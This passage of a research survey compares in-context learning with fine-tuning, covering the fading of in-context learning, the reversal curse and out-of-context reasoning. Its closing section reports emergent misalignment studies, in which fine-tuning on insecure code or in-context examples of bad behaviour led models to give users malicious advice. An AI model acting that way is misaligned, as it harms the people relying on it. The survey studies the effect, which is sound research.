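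The Omniglot experiments used new characters at test time, but the task was always to match drawings. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of pretraining tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on linear regression with eight coefficients, noisy outputs and up to 16 examples per prompt. Each set of coefficients counted as one task, and each transformer's pretraining data contained a fixed number of tasks.

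A transformer can get a low loss on such data in two ways. It can store the pretraining tasks and identify which one fits the examples, or it can use a general method such as ridge regression. Suppose each task has one coefficient, the pretraining tasks had coefficients 1 and 4, and the prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), from a new task with coefficient 2. The squared errors on these examples total 5 for coefficient 1 and 20 for coefficient 4. With a noise variance of 0.25, the best predictor limited to stored tasks puts almost all its weight on coefficient 1, so it predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 predicts 5.7, close to the true answer of 6.

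With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformers behaved like the predictor limited to stored tasks. They did as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more pretraining tasks, their performance on new tasks improved and approached that of ridge regression.

The researchers then increased the number of training sequences without adding tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data moved the transformers' predictions back towards those based on the stored tasks, while above it the predictions moved closer to ridge regression. Near the threshold, even the standard training run contained thousands of sequences for every task, so a lack of repetition can't explain why the transformers did not memorise the tasks.

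Minimizing next-token loss does not fully explain this result. The predictor limited to stored tasks has the lowest possible loss on the pretraining data, because the data contain no other tasks. A transformer that reached this loss could not have solved new tasks. Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' transformers did worse than this predictor on the pretraining tasks and much better on new ones.

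Raventós and colleagues therefore call the behaviour non-Bayesian, which is accurate if the prior contains only the pretraining tasks. Ridge regression is Bayesian with a prior that covers every possible set of coefficients, but the pretraining data alone don't justify that prior.

Transformers with more layers or a wider network needed more varied data before they generalised. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, reduced the variety needed.

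### How the ability fades

Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on up to 1,024 tasks and saw its predictions first approach those of ridge regression, then move away. The turning point came later with more tasks. The training step at which it occurred was roughly proportional to the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the tasks nearly doubled the time.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found a similar decline on Omniglot. They used only bursty sequences, so the context always contained the answer and the transformer never needed to memorise anything. The 2022 experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, but Singh and colleagues continued most of their runs to 50 million. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then declined while the training loss kept falling, so someone monitoring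 only the loss would have missed the decline.

Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline. With more characters, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly. A moderately skewed distribution delayed the decline. The decline also appeared when the researchers replaced the drawings with Llama models' internal representations of tokens, grouped into 3,200 classes. L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, seemed to prevent it. Developers often train small language models for much longer than usual to get more out of them, which might cause the models to lose in-context learning.

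Accuracy on the in-weights test rose very slowly, even late in training, which is hard to explain if memorised labels gradually replaced copied ones. Follow-up experiments with two-layer transformers found that the final strategy is a hybrid. The transformer recalls the character's label from its weights but chooses only among labels that appear in the context, so it fails a test in which the right label is missing. The hybrid and in-context learning share the second layer and compete to determine the output, but the slow development of the hybrid helps in-context learning to emerge.

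Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, analysed a model that contains two separate predictors:

f(x) = α(x) g(x) + (1 − α(x)) h(x)

Here g uses only what the weights store about the query, h uses only the labels in the context, and α(x) selects whichever has the lower expected error for that input. The error of g falls as the input appears more often in training. The error of h can't fall below a certain level if the context contains irrelevant labels, because h can't ignore them completely.

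Suppose there are ten possible labels and one input always has the same label. After that input has appeared n times, a standard estimator gives its label a probability of (n + ½)/(n + 5). For a context of eight examples, one of them irrelevant, the bound with the paper's example settings implies that the loss of h is at least 0.028.

| Appearances in training | Loss using the weights | Lowest loss using the context |
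|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.028 |

The context is the better source of answers for rare inputs, and the weights are better for common ones. As training continues, inputs that were once rare become common, and in-context learning fades. This also explains the effects of rare classes and skewed frequencies. Bryan Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain Singh and colleagues' main result, because there the context could in theory give answers as good as those from the weights. In some of their own experiments of that type, in-context learning persisted.

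*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the order in which strategies appear as a trade-off between fit and complexity. A general method has an early advantage because it is simpler than a store of thousands of tasks. As evidence from the training data accumulates, the better fit of the stored tasks can outweigh their complexity.

### Two thresholds

A transformer may be prevented from memorising its tasks by too little training time or too little capacity. Nguyen and Nallamala (2025), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argued that time is the limit, against the view that limited capacity forces a network to generalise. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy find that each explanation is right for a different threshold.

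Gibson and colleagues used a set-up from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) that reproduces both the diversity threshold and the fading. The data come from Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. A chain with ten symbols has a table of 100 transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of chains.

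The transformer can predict the next symbol by counting what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. This works for any chain but needs a fairly long sequence. It can instead identify which training chain produced the sequence and use the stored table for that chain, which needs less context but fails on new chains.

| Training chains | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The transformer memorises the chains and never learns to count |
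| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns to count and later switches to memorised chains |
| More than about 7,000 | It learns to count and probably never switches |

The lower threshold results from a race between learning to count and memorising the chains. Learning to count takes about the same time however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more influence over the output, which weakens the training signal to the other, so a small lead can become permanent. In 64 runs with 94 chains and different random starts, the transformer either learned to count early or still had not done so after 50,000 steps.

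Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the network learned to count or memorise. When they slowed the learning of the counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. This changed only the training updates, not the network's capacity, so capacity can't explain the shift. When they sped up memorising by giving one layer the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

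The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. The time between learning to count and switching to memorised chains grew in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)<sup>2</sup>, where K is the number of chains, so it quadruples each time the gap between K and 7,000 halves. The threshold of 7,000 is extrapolated, and a separate estimate from the share of chains memorised gives about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the main bottleneck was the later layers that turn a task vector into transition probabilities. Removing one of these layers lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

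A transformer that has memorised the chains still uses its context to identify the right one. It loses task learning but keeps task recognition. In the Omniglot experiments, by contrast, the transformer stopped relying on which label went with which drawing. "Fading" therefore refers to two different changes, and an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

The memorising circuit can also generalise. The simplified version predicted new chains nearly as well as counting does when its task vector had room for all 100 transition probabilities and the training chains were diverse enough. So finding task vectors in a language model doesn't prove that the model can only recognise tasks it already knows.

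### From toy models to language models

The fading experiments repeated their data far more than ordinary pretraining does. Over 50 million steps with 1,600 characters, each character was the query more than 31,000 times, even with only one sequence per step. A language model reads most of its training text once or a few times, and that text contains many more kinds of task. Both differences should slow memorising and favour general methods. The available measurements fit this. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, the gap in loss between early and late tokens appeared and then stayed level, and in the Pythia models the attention heads behind few-shot answers were still getting stronger late in training.

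In the toy experiments, however, more capacity raised the number of tasks needed for lasting generalisation, and language models have vastly more capacity than a two-layer transformer. Researchers have no agreed way to count the tasks in web text, so they can't say how far above or below such a threshold a given language model is.

Fine-tuning resembles the toy experiments more closely, because the datasets are small and repetitive. Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini Nano to memorise certain data and found that its in-context learning got worse. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding examples to the context during fine-tuning prevents this. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on translating English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German, writing database queries, and turning sentences into structured commands.

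Ordinary fine-tuning, with no examples in the context, made the translation models less able to use a closely related example. Fine-tuning with randomly chosen examples in the context reduced this ability further. After that training, the models were almost equally accurate whether or not the context contained a very similar sentence with its translation, and a separate measure of in-context learning fell steadily during training. Random examples rarely help with translating the sentence at hand, so the models learned not to use them, much as the Omniglot transformers learned not to use their context when few sequences were bursty.

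Always choosing the most similar examples caused a different problem. The models used related examples well but translated worse when nothing similar was available. They were also more likely to copy blindly, which the researchers measured by attaching the wrong translations to the examples and checking whether the model reproduced one regardless of which source sentence it belonged to. The models did not have the same trouble with unfamiliar inputs when writing database queries, probably because the pool of examples was so small that even the most similar ones were often unrelated.

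Malu and colleagues got the best overall results by mixing random and similar examples. Some training prompts had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had one example chosen for its similarity among several random ones. The models then had to learn the task in their weights and judge which examples were relevant. This resembles training on the skewed Omniglot data, where memorizing helped with common characters and using the context helped with rare ones. The similarity supports the idea that the mix of training data also governs how much language models rely on their weights or on the context. But these models had already acquired in-context learning in pretraining, so the experiments show how later data preserve or erode it. The evidence on how it first arises still comes mostly from small networks and artificial data.

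## Does learning in context generalise differently from fine-tuning?

To test whether putting information in a model's prompt or in its fine-tuning data affects what the model can do with it, researchers supply the same information each way and ask questions that the information answers only indirectly. The best-known difference appears when a question reverses the order of a fact.

### The reversal curse

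In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on facts about made-up celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that this was meant to avoid conflicts with the pretraining text. The name always came before the description for 30 of the celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, in per cent, on new questions.

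| Order in the training data | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The zeros reflect the reversal curse: a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". The researchers also checked the probabilities, in case the model had learned something too weak to show up in its answers. Given a description, models of four sizes assigned the right name no more probability than a random one.

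More varied training didn't help. The training data already included 30 other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, which could have taught the model that such facts can be reversed. Berglund and colleagues also tried a question-and-answer format and, with a smaller model, a dataset of 40,000 documents.

When the sentence was in the prompt instead, with three demonstrations of the task, all the GPT-3 models reversed it 97% to 100% of the time, including the one with only 350 million weights. This test was much easier, however, because the prompt contained the one fact the question was about, while the fine-tuned model had to find it among many.

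The way models learn to predict text suggests an explanation. Leaving out the word "is", the loss on "A is B" is

−log p(A) − log p(B | A)

so the update makes B more probable after A. By Bayes' rule, p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B), and a reasoner who ignored word order would therefore also come to expect A after B. But a language model calculates the probability of a name after a description in a separate forward pass on a different text, and nothing in the update makes the two probabilities agree. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation, in which the update adds information about B to the model's representation of A but not the other way around. If the whole sentence is in the context, attention heads can draw on both halves of it when the question arrives.

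The effect probably extends to real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to give out personal information. But Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

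*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. Training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, greatly improved performance on reversed questions for the same amount of computation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. The curse therefore seems to come from training a model to predict text from left to right, rather than from storing facts in weights as such.

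### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison stricter by putting all or a large part of the training set into the context. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on mostly invented facts and words, so that pretraining could not supply the answers. They scored the model on whether it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

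| Test | Example | Context compared with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | Find the name from the description | Near-perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Invented comparisons | "Femp are more dangerous than glon", so glon are less dangerous than femp | Better in context, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Much better in context |
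| Network of invented categories, reversals and syllogisms | "Gruds are a type of abmes", so abmes include gruds | Better in context |
| Same network, held-out categories | Infer everything about a category from its parent category | Almost no difference, and difficult for both |

The category network had the same structure as real knowledge about animals and objects, but with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives. It had 110 categories, which the researchers described in 2,200 short articles. For a held-out category, the articles stated only which larger category it belonged to.

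On the celebrity questions, the fine-tuned model scored near zero, while guessing among the four names would have scored about 25%. According to Lampinen and colleagues, the model always chose names that had followed descriptions in training, whatever the question was. Its score therefore reflects a bias learned in fine-tuning as well as missing knowledge.

The gap may be narrower on the invented comparisons more because of the nonsense words than because of the logic. When the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names, in-context accuracy fell considerably. On the category network, fine-tuning alone did better than chance even on reversed facts, perhaps because the model could infer the answer from related facts. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings might link them to birds without reversing "birds include eagles".

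The model did worse as the context got longer, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only a random eighth of the fine-tuning documents in context, relying on many documents repeating the same information. In-context learning still usually generalised better, but a smaller Gemini model did better with fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms in the category network. The study tested only Gemini models and no reasoning models, so the size of the advantage could be quite different in current systems.

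### Adding inferences to the training data

If a model can draw an inference in context, it can write the inference down, and its developers can train on the result. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the local version, a model read one sentence at a time and listed rephrasings and reversals of it. For instance, it could turn "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global version, the model had the whole training set in its context and wrote out what followed from combining one document with the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned on the original data plus these inferences.

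On the celebrities, this raised fine-tuning to about the same near-perfect level as in-context learning. It also clearly improved results on the comparisons and syllogisms. On the category network, it often beat in-context learning and even helped with questions that only reworded a fact from training, but held-out categories remained hard. The global version generally worked best on that network, by a small margin.

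The added sentences worked better as separate training examples than in a single document. In a document that states the same fact three times, the model can predict the second and third statements from the first, so their loss is small and they change the weights little. When the statements are separate examples, the model has to predict each one from its weights.

The remedy puts the reversed fact in the training data, so the model can learn it in the ordinary way. Fine-tuning itself doesn't get better at reversing facts. The dataset also gains no new information, because the extra computation only makes explicit what already followed from it. This takes more work before training, and someone has to anticipate which kinds of inference will matter.

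### Latent learning and memory of past episodes

In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that models are generally weak at this, and that the reversal curse is one example. It argues that training stores information in a form suited to the task at hand, and that the model often can't use it for a different task later.

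They tested this on small transformers trained from scratch. In one experiment, the training data contained thousands of codebooks, each assigning a code symbol to each of 40 tokens. Some documents listed a codebook's pairs and others used them to encode a message. For some codebooks, the researchers included certain pairs only in the lists, never in an encoded message. The transformer could recite these pairs, and it could encode with them when the list was in its context. Without the list, it almost never encoded them correctly, even though it had learned both the pairs and how to encode.

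In the reversal experiment, the training data stated 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 of them (99%) in reverse as well. The transformer still scored close to zero on the 200 reversals left out.

People can sometimes solve such problems by recalling the occasion when they learned something, which psychologists call episodic memory. To imitate this, the researchers put a relevant training document back into the context, usually along with some irrelevant ones. The transformers then did very well on both the codebooks and the reversals. Irrelevant documents alone made little difference, so the improvement didn't come from the longer context.

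The transformers also had to learn to use such a document. Some of the ordinary training documents stated a fact in both directions, or gave a codebook and then a message encoded with it, so earlier text helped predict later text. When the researchers removed these documents, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks. This fits the evidence that in-context learning depends on training data in which the context is useful.

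Retrieval also helped in a maze modelled on the rat experiments, where an agent had to find objects that it had often passed but never had as a goal. But the agent still did far worse than on familiar goals, perhaps because it had to plan a long series of moves as well as recall a location.

The researchers picked the relevant document themselves, a method known as oracle retrieval. A real system has to find it among millions, and the right document may have few words in common with the question. The advantage of retrieval is that nobody has to guess in advance what people will ask, as they must when they add inferences to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuned models sometimes combine facts from separate training documents, though usually with low accuracy.

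### Where fine-tuning does better

In all these tests, a model must use a fact in a way that did not appear in its training data. Fine-tuning looks much better when the test items are new examples of the same kind as the training items.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this with artificial languages whose sentences are strings of symbols such as digits. A grammar determines which strings are allowed. One rule, for example, replaces a placeholder with either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and other rules combine the placeholders into longer strings. The researchers gave each of 18 open models (0.5 to 13 billion weights) up to 1,024 strings without instructions, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data.

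The loss after fine-tuning isn't directly comparable with the loss in context, because the weights and the prompt both differ. The researchers therefore checked whether a model gave allowed strings a higher probability than strings with a few errors. Their score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen allowed string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

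On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning was better, although a few models did almost as well in context. On strings from other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the language was similar to the one in training. In-context learning also varied more, improving with model size and depending on which symbols the language used, while fine-tuned models of all sizes performed about equally well. In these experiments, in-context learning had no general advantage on unfamiliar material. Its advantage in the reversal tests seems to come from having the whole statement available when the model answers the question, which matters less when the task is to learn a statistical pattern from many examples.

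Ghosh and colleagues attribute the conflicting results of earlier comparisons mainly to unequal conditions. Some studies gave the two methods different numbers of examples or models of different sizes. Others fine-tuned for only one pass over the data, which may be too little. The number of examples also matters. In a preliminary experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, models had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. In-context learning usually did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

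### What each method costs

In-context learning uses computation in every new session, while fine-tuning uses most of its computation at the start. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, because the software also has to calculate the gradient. Training on a manual ten times therefore takes about as much computation as reading it thirty times. If people ask thousands of questions about the manual in separate sessions, fine-tuning uses less computation overall, provided it works. Software can narrow the difference by saving the internal activity from one reading and reusing it, but the model still has to draw on that saved activity for every later token.

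The context also holds a limited amount of text, and its effect ends with the session unless someone trains the model's weights to reproduce it. Text that fits in the context can still interfere with other text there, as Lampinen and colleagues found with their largest datasets.

Fine-tuning has lasting effects, but it can damage abilities the model already had, including in-context learning, because the new material shares the same weights as everything learned in pretraining. A wrong or outdated fact is also harder to remove from the weights than from a prompt, where deleting the sentence and reprocessing the rest removes all trace of it.

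### A common measure

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, propose a way to measure both methods on the same scale. Their measure is the gain, the number of bits by which some data reduce a model's loss on a new query. (The loss is in bits if the logarithm has base 2.) The average gain is

expected gain = information stored about the query + correction of the model's prior − loss in using what is stored

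or, in symbols,

E[Γ] = I(Q; Z) + KL(P\*<sub>Q</sub> ‖ p<sub>0</sub>) − E[KL(P\*<sub>Q|Z</sub> ‖ p<sub>Z</sub>)]

Q is the query and its true answer, and Z is the memory of the data, which is either the internal activity computed from a prompt or the fine-tuned weights. P\* is the true probabilities, p<sub>0</sub> is the model's predictions without the data, and p<sub>Z</sub> is its predictions with the memory. KL is the divergence used in Xie and colleagues' theorem. I(Q; Z) is the mutual information, or how much a perfect reader of the memory would learn about the answer.

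Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two answers that are equally likely to be true, and a document settles which is right. With the document in its context, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. After fine-tuning on the document, it can repeat the document's wording, but when a question asks for the fact in reverse, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

| Bits | Document in context | Fine-tuned, question reversed |
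|---|---|---|
| Information stored | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correction of the prior | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Loss in using what is stored | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Gain | 1.17 | 0.32 |

Fine-tuning has only removed the model's bias towards one answer. In these terms, the reversal curse is a failure to use stored information. The same formula applies to Min and colleagues' random labels. Examples that contain no information about the right answer can only correct the model's prior, for instance by showing which labels are possible.

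The equation is exact for any model, and its two-line proof just adds and subtracts the same logarithms. The equation doesn't predict how large any of its terms will be. Measuring them separately requires knowing the true probabilities, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

Chlon and Huang use the equation to derive limits for artificial data, where the probabilities are known. A model that can read only 16 examples can't gain more than the information in those examples plus the correction of the prior. If fine-tuning on a larger set measurably gains more than that, it must be better than any method restricted to those 16 examples, so there is no need to test those methods. They tried this on a small transformer trained on linear regression. When all the examples fitted into the context, in-context learning beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query. When the transformer could read only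 the last 16 examples, fine-tuning overtook in-context learning once there were 256 examples. The rule was conclusive in 25 of 64 comparisons, and correct in all 25.

With real text they had to use a statistical test instead, which compares in-context learning and fine-tuning on new queries and so requires running both. Over 32 comparisons on GPT-2, the test picked the better method in 97% of 64,000 simulated series of queries and the worse one in four series. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare sometimes predicted new passages better than in-context learning, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, even when all the text fitted into the context. GPT-2 is a 2019 model, and the version tested has only 124 million weights, so a current model might make much better use of the same context.

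The paper is an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its claims to be first need some qualification. Chlon and Huang say that nobody had made context and weights comparable in this way or turned the comparison into a rule with a guarantee. By their own account, the equation refines a 2009 method for splitting up forecast scores, and the gain is a special case of a 2020 measure of usable information. They also cite earlier comparisons of the two methods, including Lampinen and colleagues'. The model that Bryan Chan and colleagues analysed in 2024 also chooses between weights and context by expected error, but their analysis gives no guarantee for that choice on new data. The guaranteed rule may well be new, but so far only Chlon and Huang have reported testing it.

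## Can a model infer what its training data never states?

A model fine-tuned on "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. In other experiments, though, fine-tuned models have reached correct conclusions that aren't stated in any training document. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant training data are absent from the model's context.

### From a description to behaviour

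*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) contrasts in-context learning with out-of-context reasoning, in which a training document influences the model's answer to a prompt even though the link between the two is not obvious and takes some understanding to see. To test for this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", but included no examples of Pangolin's replies. They then asked in English how Pangolin would answer a question about the weather. A model that used the description would reply in German, and it had to do so without writing out any reasoning first.

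When each description appeared in only one wording, the models' accuracy was about 0%, compared with 2% for GPT-3 without fine-tuning. The models succeeded when the researchers reworded each description in 300 ways, and rewording just a tenth of the training items raised accuracy above 2%. The variety presumably helped because a model can store a repeated sentence as a string of words, but 300 versions have little in common except their meaning. Larger models did better. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the models had to combine two facts from separate documents, and they only partly succeeded.

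Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses a broader definition that covers any conclusion requiring non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context. In his example, a model must immediately answer who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Reaching the answer, Camilo José Cela, requires her birth year and the winner for that year. Evans concedes that one often can't be sure a model hasn't memorised an answer, though it is unlikely to have memorised this combination of facts. He says the reasoning could happen in the forward pass or, in some cases, during training.

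### A city known only by its distances

The chatbot's training data still stated the facts the model needed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer a fact that follows only from many documents together. They gave a city a code name, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict its distance and direction from known cities. One distance places the hidden city on a circle around the known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance shows which point is the city.

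The researchers hid Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos in this way. They gave distances only to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a short distance could not reveal the answer, and they added noise so that the figures would not match any the model had memorised. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples, and the model saw each example once. They fine-tuned ten models, each with different code names and a different order of examples.

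When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. A model that had learned the five cities, but not which code name belonged to which, would score 20%. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about local food. They gave the correct food a probability of 57% when the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries, although the training data mentioned only distances and directions.

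However, the models could not use what they had inferred for everything. Their predictions for distant cities were off by 283 kilometres on average, but they did worse on cities closer than 2,000 kilometres, including the hidden city itself. A person who had worked out that City 50337 is Paris would know that its distance from Paris is zero. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in their training data.

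Treutlein and colleagues also tested four other kinds of hidden information:

| Training data | Hidden information | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single tosses of named coins | Each coin's probability of heads | Low accuracy, but a detectable difference between coins with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 named functions, such as 19 and 6 | The rule, such as "divide by 3 and round down" | Correct definitions for most simple functions, but trouble with more complex ones |
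| Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions they were | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability for the correct value on average |

The last task shows why the model has to combine examples. Suppose X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even, and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. None of these facts determines a value on its own, but the first and third together make X3 zero. The second then makes X2 zero, so X1 must be one.

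The coins require combining far more data. In 100 tosses, a coin with a 0.7 probability of heads typically gives about 65 to 75 heads, and one with a 0.8 probability gives about 76 to 84. Distinguishing the two with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models were poor at stating the probability, but those trained on the 0.8 coin assigned a higher probability to the answer "0.8" than those trained on the 0.7 coin. The researchers could use this difference to tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

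To check that models were not just guessing plausible functions, the researchers asked them to define one function using the names of the others. A model that knew only the list of 19 functions would be right one time in 19. The fine-tuned models could also calculate an input from an output, which seems to conflict with the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models were applying what they had learned about inverting functions in pretraining, which they couldn't do for an arbitrary link between a name and a description. Combining two functions was much harder, and the models beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to the output of another.

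GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. On three of these, it was no better at the training task, so those gains did not come from learning the training data more accurately.

On all five tasks, GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training documents in its context than after fine-tuning, and on the cities, coins and sums it did no better than the baselines. In the reversal experiments, putting the information in context had worked better than fine-tuning. The results probably differ because locating a city takes a calculation over many sentences, and the researchers did not let the model write out its steps. Fine-tuning also used up to 32,000 relevant examples. Treutlein and colleagues had chosen the tasks to suit fine-tuning and did not try to improve the prompts, and GPT-4 did better in context in their preliminary tests. Their result therefore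 doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally better at induction.

The researchers studied this because a developer who removes a dangerous fact from the training data may leave hints from which a model could reconstruct it. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage this, since even on simple tasks the results varied a lot between training runs and wordings of the question. Ordinary training data are also much messier than thousands of documents about one hidden city.

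### Models that describe their own behaviour

The hidden information can also be a fact about the model's own behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to choose the riskier of two options, without labels showing which option was risky. When the researchers then questioned the models, they described themselves as risk-taking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that a model trained on examples of insecure code could also state "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to describe its code.

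In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could work out which description in its training data matched the behaviour it was shown. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then filled the context with replies in the style of one chatbot, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

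GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, compared with 49% without any replies. These replies raised the odds by a factor of about five, but they should have raised them more, because only one of the three chatbots answers in German. Abduction failed in the other cases. Replies full of vowels made GPT-4o less likely to call itself Axolotl, and GPT-4o mini showed no sign of abduction with any of the chatbots.

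In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model that had first learned the descriptions began half its words with vowels after four rounds, while a model without them needed all seven. The descriptions evidently made the behaviour easier to learn. It is less clear that the model identified itself as Axolotl, because the share of answers giving that name rose at first and then fell below its starting point. Imran and colleagues suggest that later training may have made the model forget the name.

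They also propose two explanations for the Pangolin result. The model might infer a description from the replies and then find the matching name, or training might have linked the name so closely to German that German text activates it directly. Asking which chatbot would not have written the replies, for example, could help distinguish the two, since in their view a direct link would not be enough to answer that question.

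### Emergent misalignment

Inferences from training data can also change a model's behaviour far more than its trainers intended. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for instance by giving users malicious advice. One explanation is that the model generalises from the malicious intent implied by the code.

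In a control experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers gave the requests for insecure code a harmless motive, such as teaching computer security, and the misalignment did not appear. The misalignment therefore depended on what the code implied about its writer, and can't have come from fine-tuning in general or from learning to write insecure code as such.

Without such a control, a broad change in behaviour is hard to interpret. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using fewer than a hundred examples for each. He expected the first model to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed, sometimes drastically,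 but in similar ways and with no clear political direction.

When Terry asked the models to justify their most extreme answers, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. He suggests that the training may have taught them to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having, or may have made them less coherent. In either case, the models had not inferred a political outlook from the teams. Training a third model on a random mixture of teams would help separate these effects.

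Examples in the context can cause misalignment too. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families examples of bad behaviour in one narrow domain and asked them harmless questions about something else. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the domain. Two examples were enough to produce some misaligned answers. The first version of the paper, from 2025, which used three models, reported rates of 2% to 17% with 64 examples and up to 58% with 256.

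Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning before answering did not reliably protect them. Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to continue the pattern in its context. Consistent with this, telling the models to put safety first lowered the rate, and telling them to put the context first raised it.

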